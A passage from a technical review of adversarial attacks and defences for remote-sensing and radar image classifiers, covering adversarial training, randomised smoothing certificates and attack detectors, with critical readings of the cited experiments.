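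On UCM, Li and colleagues' finished method scored 80.9% on clean images and 80.3% on attacked ones, against about 76% and 75% for their version of ordinary adversarial training. However, their attack was evidently weak, since the undefended network still scored 72.7% under it at a budget of 0.03, or roughly 8/255. The undefended ResNet-18 that Yu and colleagues attacked with FGSM scored only 33.9% on the same dataset. Li and colleagues' PGD had an "iteration step" of 1, which may mean that it took only one step. On a second dataset, accuracy also fell more gradually under PGD than under FGSM, although a working multi-step attack should do more damage.

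The paper does not describe regenerating the attacked images against the finished network, which classifies every image at six scales and so gives an attacker more to account for. It acknowledges that protection against more sophisticated attacks is uncertain. The method may work, but the experiments do not test adaptive attacks, so they provide little evidence of protection against a capable attacker.

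Researchers have also extended adversarial training to object detectors. *Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness* (2025) balances training across object categories and reports substantial gains under PGD attacks on DIOR, a dataset of aerial images.

### Radar on small chips

A radar satellite or drone that has to recognise targets on board may have too little power or memory to run a robust network. In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe and colleagues therefore train a robust network first and then shrink it to fit a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task.

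A network's layers consist of channels, each of which computes one kind of feature. The program estimates how much time or memory the chip would save without each channel, divides this by a measure of the channel's importance, and removes the channel with the highest result. It then attacks the smaller network with 20-step PGD and repeats the process until robust accuracy has dropped by more than 5% of its starting value. After a short round of further adversarial training, the program rounds the weights to eight bits.

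The team tried three network designs on MSTAR. The table gives accuracy in percent under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Network | Clean, full size | Attacked, full size | Clean, compressed | Attacked, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.57 | 75.71 | 97.48 | 73.77 |
| AlexNet | 92.29 | 75.42 | 92.41 | 73.11 |
| Two-Stream | 94.76 | 83.79 | 94.06 | 82.47 |

AlexNet shrank from 228 megabytes to 12.5 and lost only 2.3 points of robust accuracy. On a smaller board, comparable to chips built for space, a version of AlexNet tuned for speed took 0.49 milliseconds per image instead of 2.55 and kept 71.59% accuracy under attack.

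This test attacks the trained network directly with white-box access, so it is adaptive in the basic sense. But it uses the training attack with twice as many steps, and AutoAttack might well lower the scores. The eight-bit rounding can also mask gradients, but this is unlikely to explain the results, because robust accuracy before and after rounding differed by less than one point in every comparison.

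Wickramasinghe and colleagues also used ship images from FUSAR-Ship, with 500 for training and 4,006 for testing. Their best network, choosing among five classes, correctly classified 54.52% of clean images and 42.36% of images under attack. They attribute the low accuracy to a difficult dataset with severe class imbalance. Their experiments compare large robust networks with small robust ones, rather than robust networks with ordinary ones, so it isn't clear how much adversarial training itself reduced accuracy on clean images.

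### Hyperspectral images under AutoAttack

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran the most demanding test of these remote-sensing defences in their hyperspectral study. They trained a ResNet-18 with five-step PGD and tested it against several attacks at 8/255. The last column shows results for RSAT, an earlier variant of adversarial training for remote sensing that trains the network first on clean images, then on an equal mixture of clean and attacked ones. All figures are accuracy in percent.

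| Scene | Clean | Carlini-Wagner | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | RSAT under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavia | 97.09 | 90.53 | 75.33 | 72.85 | 25.22 |
| Houston | 92.50 | 83.85 | 34.20 | 27.52 | 3.58 |
| Washington | 88.14 | 80.32 | 77.92 | 77.77 | 36.91 |

Testing the Houston network only with Carlini-Wagner would have given an accuracy of 83.85%, three times the AutoAttack figure. RSAT had better clean accuracy on Houston, at 95.84%, but almost no robustness. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues think that training on so many clean images makes the network overconfident.

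In the remaining errors on the Pavia scene, samples from many classes were mistaken for "Meadows", and a large share of these were bare soil. This is probably because the attack made the spectra more alike. The average angle between the spectra of meadows and the other classes, which measures how different they are, shrank from 65.03° to 49.94° under attack, and the spectrum of bare soil came to resemble that of vegetation. In two optical datasets, EuroSAT and SAT-4, the errors were spread fairly evenly.

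Giving more weight in training to rare classes and to classes with similar spectra helped, though unevenly. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 77.77% to 89.52% on the Washington dataset but only from 27.52% to 31.56% on Houston. An overall score can therefore mask a class with hardly any protection, which matters if an attacker wants to hide that class.

### Attacks from outside the training budget

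An adversarially trained network is trained to resist one set of changes, typically all those of up to 8/255 per pixel value. The training objective doesn't reward resistance to other changes, even ones that are smaller overall. In a 256 by 256 colour image, shifting every value by 8/255 produces a change with an L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of 13.9. Altering a single 10 by 10 square by half the brightness range produces an L2 norm of only 8.7, but it shifts the values in that square by about 16 times the training limit.

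The MultiRobustBench benchmark tests CIFAR-10 models against nine kinds of attack, including elastic distortion and changes of colour, at 20 strengths. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points across ten models from a leading robustness ranking.

Adversarial training also protects less well against attacks with larger budgets. Under FGSM, the network that Li and colleagues trained scored 85.1% on RSSCN7 at a budget of 0.01 but only 26.7% at 0.30. Guessing would score about 14%. A budget of 0.30 is nearly a third of the brightness range, so the changes are easy to see.

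The attack in *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) moves parts of a radar image instead of changing their brightness. It places a three-by-three grid of control points on the image. Shifting a point drags the surrounding area with it, and the attacker uses the network's gradient to decide where each point should go. The central point, where the vehicle is, may move only a little, but the other eight may move further because radar classifiers rely heavily on the background. A small shift of a bright edge can change individual pixels by far more than 8/255, so the warped image can lie well outside the set the network trained on.

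In tests on MSTAR, PGD-based adversarial training of a ResNet reduced the success rate of plain PGD from 79.13% to 48.33%, a fall of 31 percentage points, and that of warping from 81.73% to 62.95%, a fall of 19. Some of the protection therefore carried over to an unfamiliar attack, but warping still fooled the defended network on nearly two-thirds of the images it would otherwise have classified correctly.

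The true vulnerability may be greater than reported. Plain PGD with full access usually fools an undefended network almost every time, so a success rate of 79% suggests a tight limit on changes to the image or too few steps. It is also unclear from the study whether the attacker generated new images against the defended network. For now the threat is confined to image files, because it would be difficult to produce such a warp in a real radar return. Zhang, Qin and colleagues suggest that deceptive jamming, which sends false echoes to the sensor, might one day do it.

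### Small datasets and lost accuracy

Adversarial training is unusually prone to overfitting. As training continues, accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then declines, which researchers call robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* therefore reports each method's results at both the best and the last point in training. Designers can stop at the best point if they set aside some labelled images to find it, but then they can't train on those images. Few can be spared from UCM's 100 images per class or the 500 training images from FUSAR-Ship.

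The loss of clean accuracy is easy to overlook because papers often omit the accuracy of an ordinary network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this baseline for 186 adversarially trained models of everyday images, comparing nearly all of them with an undefended network of the same or a closely related design. The average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 (14.0 counting only exact design matches), and 8.5 on ImageNet, where the perturbation budget was only 4/255.

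CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with 500 training images each, whereas CIFAR-10 has ten classes with 5,000 each. Remote-sensing datasets are closer to CIFAR-100, and usually smaller still, so the larger loss on CIFAR-100 may be the better guide. Few remote-sensing papers report the figures needed to check this.

Most of this research uses the RobustBench ranking as a yardstick. In April 2026, the top model on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255 had 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack. It is a very large network trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images. Progress has been substantial, since the best adversarially trained model in the 2018 audit kept only 47% accuracy under attack. But the top model still gets about a quarter of attacked images wrong, and its clean accuracy is below the 99.5% that the best ordinary networks reach.

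The runner-up's measured robustness depends on the attack used. It takes a network similar to the leader's and adds a step that suppresses small variations in the features. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, higher than the leader, but an attack using BPDA reduced that to 73.10% and eliminated the apparent improvement. The 75.71% for Attn-CNN in *ARMOR* is not directly comparable with these scores because it comes from a different kind of image and a weaker attack.

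### Does anyone attack land-cover maps?

In *Demotivate Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing*, Chan-Hon-Tong, Lenczner and Plyer (2021) question whether most of the field needs adversarial training, arguing that most uses of remote sensing face no attacker. Land-cover mapping, for example, is neither urgent nor safety-critical, and anyone wanting to fool it from the ground would have to make very large physical changes. They also ask whether adversarial training could help models work in new places. A model trained in one place often does badly in another, where roofs and weather look different, and practice on difficult images might make it more adaptable.

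The main experiment compared three networks that marked roofs in aerial images from AIRS, a dataset covering Christchurch in New Zealand. The first had ordinary training, the second had adversarial training with FGSM, and the third had ordinary training with extra images from two other datasets. The experiment also tested how well the networks worked on images of a different place, the German town of Vaihingen, from the ISPRS dataset. All the images were converted to greyscale because AIRS and ISPRS record different colour bands. The score was the overlap between the predicted and true roof areas, as a percentage of the total area covered by either. The attack was FGSM at 2/255.

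| Test images | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christchurch | 74 | 72 | 85 |
| Christchurch, attacked | 63 | 68 | 77 |
| Vaihingen | 58 | 62 | 80 |
| Vaihingen, attacked | 44 | 54 | 69 |

When attacked on images of Christchurch, the ordinary network lost 11 points and the defended one lost four. Extra data made far more difference when the network was tested on images of Germany, bringing the overlap to 80, the same as for a network trained on ISPRS images. Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues conclude that robustness to attacks and robustness to new places are uncorrelated.

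That slightly overstates the results in the table, since the defended network scored four points higher than the ordinary one in Vaihingen, a modest improvement. In Christchurch, the network with extra data scored 77 under attack, against 68 for the defended network, a result that is not discussed in the study. The network with extra data lost more points than the defended one, but it started far enough ahead to keep its lead. That lead probably wouldn't survive a stronger attack, since one FGSM step at 2/255 is about the mildest test in use.

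A second experiment, on object detection, fits their conclusion better. Adversarial training would have taken too much computation, so they used a training penalty that stops small changes in the image from causing large changes in the network's features. One detector's score for finding vehicles in VEDAI, an aerial dataset, was 53 on clean images and 30 under attack. The penalty left the clean score at 53 and raised the attacked score to 36. Extra data raised the clean score to 62 but the attacked score only to 31. With another network, however, the penalty lowered the clean score on one dataset from 60 to 49.

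Other researchers start from the opposite premise to ONERA's. Xu and colleagues describe most geoscience and remote-sensing tasks as "highly safety-critical", and *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* singles out disaster response and military reconnaissance. Czaja and colleagues describe obstacles to carrying out an attack on the ground, which gives ONERA some support, but an insider or a dishonest reseller can avoid those obstacles by editing the image file.

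The disagreement is narrower than the title of the ONERA study suggests. Its conclusion is that adversarial defence has "little relevance in remote sensing applications without adversarial examples threats", and its own figures show the defence working when there is an attack. What remains is a judgement about how often attacks happen. If every error costs the same, adversarial training pays for itself once the share of attacked images exceeds

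clean accuracy lost / (clean accuracy lost + attacked accuracy gained)

For the Christchurch roofs, if overlap scores are treated as accuracies, adversarial training breaks even when 2 / (2 + 5), or 29%, of all images are attacked. For the average CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel examined, the break-even share is about 12%, assuming the undefended network gets every attacked image wrong. No one mapping crops from a trusted archive expects attacks on that scale, and they would do better to spend the money on more labelled images. The result differs for military target recognition, because the attacker chooses which images to alter and will pick the few where a mistake does the most harm.

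## What does randomisation protect, and what can be proved?

There is no proof that adversarial training will withstand new attacks. The same is true of most randomised defences, which randomly transform the image to try to disrupt a perturbation that the attacker fitted to the original. Randomised smoothing instead runs the network on many noisy copies of the image and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, the defender can prove that no change below a certain size would alter the result, although that size is very small for overhead images.

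### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known random transformation. The defence resizes each 299 by 299 pixel input photograph to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame of zeros, which allows 12,528 combinations. It needs no retraining and hardly any extra computing. On clean photographs that all the tested networks had classified correctly, it lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points.

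The table gives accuracy in percent for one of the networks, Inception-v3. DeepFool, like Carlini-Wagner, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. In the last column, the attacker knew about the defence and designed each perturbation to work on 21 fixed combinations of size and position.

| Attack | No defence | Defended, attacker unaware | Defended, attacker used 21 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
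| FGSM, 2/255 | 33.2 | 65.1 | 41.2 |
| FGSM, 10/255 | 33.0 | 52.4 | 32.8 |
| DeepFool | 0 | 98.3 | 81.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0 | 96.9 | 62.9 |

The defence did best against the two attacks that minimise the size of the perturbation. Such attacks stop soon after the label changes, so a slight disturbance probably changes it back. The perturbations also depended heavily on exact alignment. In another experiment, the attacker designed perturbations for three of the four positions that a 330-pixel image can occupy in a 331-pixel frame. With the image in the fourth position, Inception-v3 classified 70.2% of the Carlini-Wagner images correctly.

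Xie and colleagues took this as evidence that the defence was strong, but it reflects the weakness of the attacks at least as much. Athalye and colleagues eliminated the entire gain with expectation over transformation (EOT), which draws new combinations at every step. In their view, the earlier attack had overfitted to its 21 fixed combinations.

Random resizing helps against attackers who haven't prepared for it. In a 2017 competition at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Xie and colleagues combined it with an adversarially trained network and came second out of 107 teams. The same network without it would have come 56th. But all the entries faced the same 156 attacks, so the test was not adaptive. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad (2018) compared several randomised defences against black-box, grey-box and white-box attackers and concluded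 that they "cannot deter a whitebox adversary" who fully knows the defence.

### How a vote becomes a guarantee

Randomised smoothing gives a more limited guarantee, but one that an adaptive attacker cannot break. The standard version comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), which built on earlier work with looser guarantees. The defender certifies an image as follows.

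1. Make 100 copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy. Run the network on all of them and note the most common label.
2. Repeat this with 100,000 new copies and count how often that label comes up.
3. From the count, calculate p, a lower bound on the label's true probability under noise, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, output the label with a certified radius R. Otherwise abstain.

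The radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations above the mean, below which a share p of a bell curve lies. It is zero for p = 0.5 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. With σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. This is a Euclidean distance, the same as the L2 norm.

Because the defender knows only the vote, the proof considers the worst network that could have produced it. Suppose the label "airport" wins on 99% of the noisy copies. In the worst case, the other 1% all lie in the direction of the attack, beyond a flat boundary 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud of copies. When an attacker shifts the image, the whole cloud shifts with it. A shift of 0.3, or 1.2 standard deviations, brings the centre to within 1.13 standard deviations of the boundary and cuts the airport share to 87%. A shift of 0.58 puts the centre on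 the boundary and ties the vote.

### What the guarantee covers

Within the radius, the guarantee holds against every possible attack and makes no assumptions about the network. Ghamisi and colleagues write that randomised defences can lack theory and prior knowledge about the attack, and cite Cohen's method as their example. That criticism fits random resizing much better than smoothing, because smoothing's certificate follows from a theorem and requires no knowledge of the attack.

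A certified label can still be wrong, because a vote can be stable and wrong. If the image was altered before it arrived, the certificate means that the original would have received the same label, provided the original lies within the radius. An attacker can stay inside the radius and push two classes close to a tie, which makes the system abstain. This may be enough for the attacker if nobody looks at the rejected images.

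The main limitation is that the certified radius is small. Moving every value of a 256 by 256 colour image by 8/255 gives a distance of about 13.9, about 24 times the certified 0.58. An attacker limited to 0.58 could change 344 of the image's 196,608 values by eight brightness levels, or all of them by a third of a level. Even the 10 by 10 square from the earlier example, at a distance of 8.7, is far outside the guarantee.

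At σ = 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation of 64 brightness levels and a typical length of about 111, or 190 times the radius. But the noise spreads over 196,608 directions, while the attacker puts the whole perturbation into one, where the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.25.

More noise would give a larger radius, but it would also hide the image. Even if all 100,000 copies agreed, certifying a distance of 13.9 would require a σ of about 3.65, more than three and a half times the brightness range. Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels repeat the same content and the noise averages out. Higher resolution doesn't solve the problem, though, because doubling an image's width and height roughly doubles the noise it can tolerate but also doubles the distance produced by changing every pixel by 8/255.

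Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. A smoothed network may well resist larger changes, but showing this requires the usual adaptive attacks, with EOT to account for the noise.

### The cost of repeated inference

The number of copies also limits the radius, because the sample size limits how high p can be even when every copy gets the same label. The table gives the resulting maximum radii for σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence.

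| Noisy copies | Largest radius the defender can certify |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 |

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 noisy copies on a 2018 graphics card. A vote without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies and was right 65% of the time, but the system abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on only 1%.

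*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of copies can be cut by two to three orders of magnitude with little effect on the radius. This seems plausible for modest radii, since the table shows that going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 lowers the maximum radius by only about a third.

### Smoothing with a denoiser

An ordinary network does badly on very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoids retraining the classifier by putting a denoiser in front of it. The guarantee still applies because the theorem holds for any function, including a denoiser followed by a classifier.

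*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models learn to remove Gaussian noise at many different strengths, so the defender only has to choose the one that matches σ. Diffusion purifiers also add and remove noise, but they have no certificate because they don't take a vote.

Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the system classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one stated. The figures below are for ImageNet.

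| Radius | Cohen and colleagues | *Denoised Smoothing* | Diffusion denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 33 | 71.1 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 14 | 54.3 |
| 2.0 | 19 | not reported | 29.5 |
| 3.0 | 12 | not reported | 13.1 |

This is a large improvement at small radii. At a radius of 3, a smoothed network with special training did better, at 23.4%. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 in images of this size gives a change of length 12.2, about four times the largest radius in the table. Noise also reduces clean accuracy, from 88.6% for the classifier by itself to 82.8% in the system that did best at radius 0.5 and 60.0% in the one that did best at radius 3.

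Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 copies of each ImageNet photograph and report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre chip. At that rate, one certificate takes just over four hours. They processed the tiny CIFAR-10 images at 825 a second, so 100,000 copies took about two minutes.

Running the denoiser in a single step was both faster and more accurate than running it gradually. Carlini and colleagues think this is because every further step adds noise and can only destroy information about the original image. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) likewise found that extra denoising steps lowered clean accuracy.

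Single-step denoising has a weakness of its own, which Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. If ε is the noise actually added, in units of σ, and ε̂ is the denoiser's estimate of it, the classifier receives

x̂ = x + σ · (ε − ε̂)

The error left after denoising grows with σ and can make the image unlike anything the classifier saw in training. One remedy is to search for the noise that causes the most damage after denoising and train the classifier on the resulting images, much as in adversarial training. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

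### Little evidence from remote sensing

Randomised smoothing has hardly been tested on remote-sensing images. The exception is a radar experiment by Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, which uses smoothing as the baseline for a new defence. They ran a pretrained classifier for ten MSTAR vehicle types on 100 noisy copies of each image and took a vote over its predictions. Accuracy is in percent, and the last column shows the new defence.

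| Attack | No defence | σ = 0.002 | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 | Ten synthetic views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.00 | 99.45 | 28.91 | 20.00 | 94.72 |
| PGD, ε = 0.001 | 44.04 | 59.63 | 24.06 | 20.36 | 95.45 |
| PGD, ε = 0.005 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.91 | 20.55 | 94.18 |

Smoothing performed very poorly here, but the test was probably unfair. The radar classifier apparently had no training on noisy images, and it collapsed at σ = 0.01, which is less than three brightness levels. Cohen's networks worked with 25 times as much noise. A fair test would train the classifier on noisy images or put a denoiser in front of it. For optical scenes, the diffusion model in Yu and colleagues' purifier might serve as the denoiser.

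At σ = 0.002 the noise had almost no effect, and under attack a single noisy copy scored about as well as ten. Such faint noise seems unlikely to have raised clean accuracy from 90% to 99.45%. The percentages under attack are consistent with a set of 495 images for the undefended classifier and 550 for the smoothed one, so the columns may not be strictly comparable.

Brignac and colleagues did not calculate certificates, which would have been useless at σ = 0.002. With 100 copies, the certified radius could not exceed 0.003, less than a change of one brightness level in one pixel. Even the weakest PGD attack could move the image by 0.128.

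Brignac and colleagues' own defence replaces the noisy copies with synthetic ones. A diffusion-based model uses the radar image to generate views of the same vehicle from random angles, and the classifier votes on those. Clean accuracy rises by nearly five points. The defence also held up against attacks that imitate real radar reflections, scoring 85.63% with ten views when the attacker added three artificial reflectors. But it has no certificate, and the attacks targeted the classifier without the view generator. The paper leaves adaptive white-box attacks to future work. Random resizing also scored well over 90% before anyone averaged gradients over the random draws, so these scores are weak evidence of robustness against a determined attacker.

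For hyperspectral images, Zhang and colleagues mention a defence that hides random parts of the input, but most of the others they list rely on special network designs. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification Using 3D Structure-invariant Transformation* (2025) tested its own transfer attack against a defence that adds random noise with a budget of 0.1 before classification, and the attack still worked well. This is unsurprising because random noise doesn't cancel a perturbation. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a linear model doesn't change the labels it assigns.

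### Tiles, bands and speckle

Satellite scenes are usually too large for a network to process whole, so software cuts them into tiles. A scene of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels makes about 1,500 tiles of 256 by 256, and certifying them all at 110 seconds each would take nearly two days. Only sharper imagery would allow more noise, because it shows each vehicle in more pixels. In a larger tile, a vehicle 15 pixels long is still 15 pixels long, and the same noise hides it.

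The chance of error also grows with the number of certificates, which is a problem for *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) because it certifies every pixel separately. If each tile's certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong certificate in the scene is about 78%. Requiring enough confidence per tile to reduce the risk for the whole scene to 0.1% lowers the largest possible radius only slightly, from 0.95 to about 0.91.

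Going from three spectral bands to 200 makes the Euclidean distance of an 8/255 change about eight times larger. Neighbouring bands contain much the same information, so a network could average out some of the added noise, but it would have to tolerate about eight times as much noise to cover the same change. *Masked Spatial-Spectral Autoencoders Are Excellent Hyperspectral Defenders* (2022) notes that the redundant bands also increase the computing load. Smoothing multiplies that load by the number of noisy copies it uses.

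Bands also differ in strength, so noise that barely affects a bright band may obscure a faint one. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions of smoothing that use different amounts of noise in different directions, which makes the protection uneven too. If p = 0.99 and the attacker alters only one band, a band with σ = 0.25 is safe against a change of up to 0.58, but one with σ = 0.02 only up to 0.047.

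Radar images contain speckle, a grainy pattern that arises when echoes from many small reflectors interfere. Speckle is not Gaussian, and it is stronger where the image is brighter. The guarantee still holds, because only the noise the defender adds has to be Gaussian. However, accuracy may fall, because a classifier that has learned to cope with speckle may not cope with noise that is equally strong in bright and dark areas.

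The closest theory is in Muravev and Petiushko's *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021). The paper certifies classifiers against gamma correction, which changes an image's brightness curve, and finds that a skewed Rayleigh distribution sometimes gives better certificates than Gaussian noise. But gamma correction applies one setting to the whole image, whereas speckle varies from pixel to pixel.

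Another option is to take the logarithm of every radar value before adding Gaussian noise, which turns multiplication into addition. The certificate would then limit ratios instead of differences. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, an attacker who altered a single pixel could multiply its value by up to 1.79 without changing the vote. This allows a large change in a bright pixel but only a small one in a dark pixel, where going from 4 brightness levels to 12 would exceed the limit.

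## Can a detector tell attacked images from clean ones?

A smoothed classifier abstains when its vote is too close. A detector adds a similar safeguard to any classifier by flagging images whose labels are unreliable. The classifier then doesn't have to label attacked images correctly, as long as the detector catches them. Detecting these images is often easier than classifying them correctly when the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

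### Scores and alarms

A detector computes a score for each image and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Some scores measure properties of the image itself, such as traces of unnatural noise. Others use the classifier's internal features. The Mahalanobis distance, for instance, measures how far an image's features are from the average for its predicted class, allowing for normal variation. A third group uses only the classifier's output. *DoFA*, a detector for radar images by Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), uses feature attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributed to the decision. Bouhlal and Brust, of the German Aerospace Center, combine measurements of the image, the model and the hardware in a detector for drones.

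When a detector flags an image, the system can reject it, but that may suit an attacker who only wants to keep a ship out of a report. The system can also send the image to a person, although people often can't see the perturbation. Independent evidence is more useful. Geoawesome, a trade publication, suggests checking the metadata for consistency and comparing the image with earlier or later collections, other sensors and other providers. An attacker who edited one optical file would then also have to alter a radar image of the same place. These checks are practical for archived images, but there may not be time for them on a drone in flight.

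### Most alarms may be false

The true positive rate is the share of attacked images that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate, or false-alarm rate, is the share of clean images that do. Making the detector more sensitive increases both. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024) report in *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* that their detector caught 66% to 86% of attacked radar images from the MSTAR dataset at a false-alarm rate of 10%, and 81% to 92% at 20%.

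Suppose an attacker has altered 10 of 10,000 incoming images. A detector that catches 86% of altered images and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones would raise about 9 true alarms and 999 false ones. Fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real, and an analyst who spent a minute on each would need nearly 17 hours to check them all.

Half of the images in Ye and colleagues' test sets were attacked, and with that mix about 90% of alarms would be real. In the example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one clean image in 1,160 for half the alarms to be real. A second check with the same error rates would leave about 7 true alarms and 100 false ones, but only if the two checks made their mistakes independently. Independent mistakes are more likely with a second sensor than with a second detector examining the same pixels.

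Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, recommend reporting the true positive rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high for satellite imagery, because a clean scene cut into 1,500 tiles would set off 15 false alarms on average.

### Attacking the classifier and detector together

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They first ran their own attack against the classifier alone, as an attacker unaware of the detector would. They then added the detector to the attack's objective.

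One way to do this is to treat the classifier and detector as a single classifier with an extra class, "attacked". If D(x) is the detector's output, positive for an alarm and negative otherwise, the score of the extra class is

G(x) = (D(x) + 1) · (highest ordinary class score)

Suppose the attacker wants the label "farmland", which already has the highest ordinary score, 8. If D is 0.5, the extra class scores 12 and wins, so the detector raises an alarm. The attacker keeps adjusting the image until D falls to −0.5. The extra class then scores 4, so "farmland" wins and there is no alarm. An ordinary targeted attack on the combined network therefore fools both the classifier and the detector.

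The table shows four of the ten detectors. The last two columns give the average Euclidean distance the attacker had to move an image, first without the detector and then with it.

| What the detector does | Images | Caught, attacker unaware | Distance, no detector | Distance, detector evaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an "attacked" class to the classifier | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Uses a separate detector network | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
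| Reads the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Checks whether randomised runs disagree | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The attacks on the first two detectors succeeded every time, with only slightly larger changes to the images. Carlini and Wagner also attacked the first detector without using its weights. They trained a substitute on separate data, and 98% of the attacks made on the substitute also fooled the original.

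The detector in the last row runs the classifier 30 times, randomly switching off neurons each time, and flags images whose results vary. It still caught 60% of attacked images when Carlini and Wagner used the combined network, because the disagreement score gave the attack poor gradients. They then sampled many fixed versions of the network and searched for an image to which they all gave the same wrong label. That attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed about five times the usual distortion, though people still couldn't see the change. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that was "not completely broken".

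Another detector flagged attacked MNIST digits by their unusual statistics, which arose because the attack had changed the images' borders, which are almost always black. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the borders alone, and on CIFAR-10 there was no detectable difference between attacked and clean images. Blank margins on satellite tiles could similarly mislead a designer into thinking a detector works.

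### Confidence thresholds

*Lie to Me* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) detects attacks on overhead scenes from the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives its chosen label. The researchers noticed that attacks tend to push images of a given class towards particular wrong classes, so they set a separate confidence threshold for each class.

For each class, they collect the confidence scores of correctly classified images and of adversarial examples. Logistic regression then fits a curve to the two groups:

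P(clean) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b · confidence)))

The threshold is −a/b, the confidence at which the curve crosses one half. For instance, if a = −36 and b = 40, the system treats any image classified with less than 90% confidence as attacked. The method leaves the classifier unchanged and adds almost no computation.

Chen and colleagues report that the detector cut the fooling rate by an average of 97.76% for FGSM, 99.77% for the basic iterative method (BIM, or iterated FGSM), 97.95% for Carlini-Wagner and 68.18% for DeepFool. The weak result against DeepFool is surprising because DeepFool stops soon after the label changes, when confidence should still be low. These percentages also leave out false alarms, so a detector that rejected every image would reduce the fooling rate by 100%.

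All four are standard attacks on the classifier, and none is designed to get past the threshold. Doing so would be easy, because the attacker can keep changing the image in the same direction after the label has changed, until the classifier is confident enough in the wrong answer. This may take a larger perturbation. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a setting for this, κ (kappa), which is the minimum lead the attacker wants the wrong class's raw score to have over every other. With UCM's 21 classes, a lead of 10 guarantees a confidence of at least 1/(1 + 20e⁻¹⁰), or 99.9%. A threshold high enough to stop such an image would also reject many clean ones.

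A retest on radar images suggests that the method can fail even against standard attacks. In *Energy-Based Adversarial Example Detection for SAR Images*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2022) applied it to three networks trained on MSTAR, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. On one network, DenseNet121, it caught 74% of BIM images when the attacker could change the whole image. On another, VGG16, it caught only about 10% of BIM or Carlini-Wagner images. These results may understate the method's performance, because the team was comparing it with their own detector and counted images with random noise as clean.

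### Energy

Zhang, Gao and colleagues replace confidence with a score called energy. A classifier with K classes gives an image x the raw scores f₁(x) to f_K(x), and the energy is

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))

Confidence depends only on the gaps between the scores, whereas energy also depends on how high they are. The scores 10, 2 and 1 give a confidence of 99.95%, and so do 3, −5 and −6. Their energies are about −10 and −3, so an energy detector would be more likely to flag the second image.

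The theory behind this treats the classifier as a model of which images are likely to occur:

log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z

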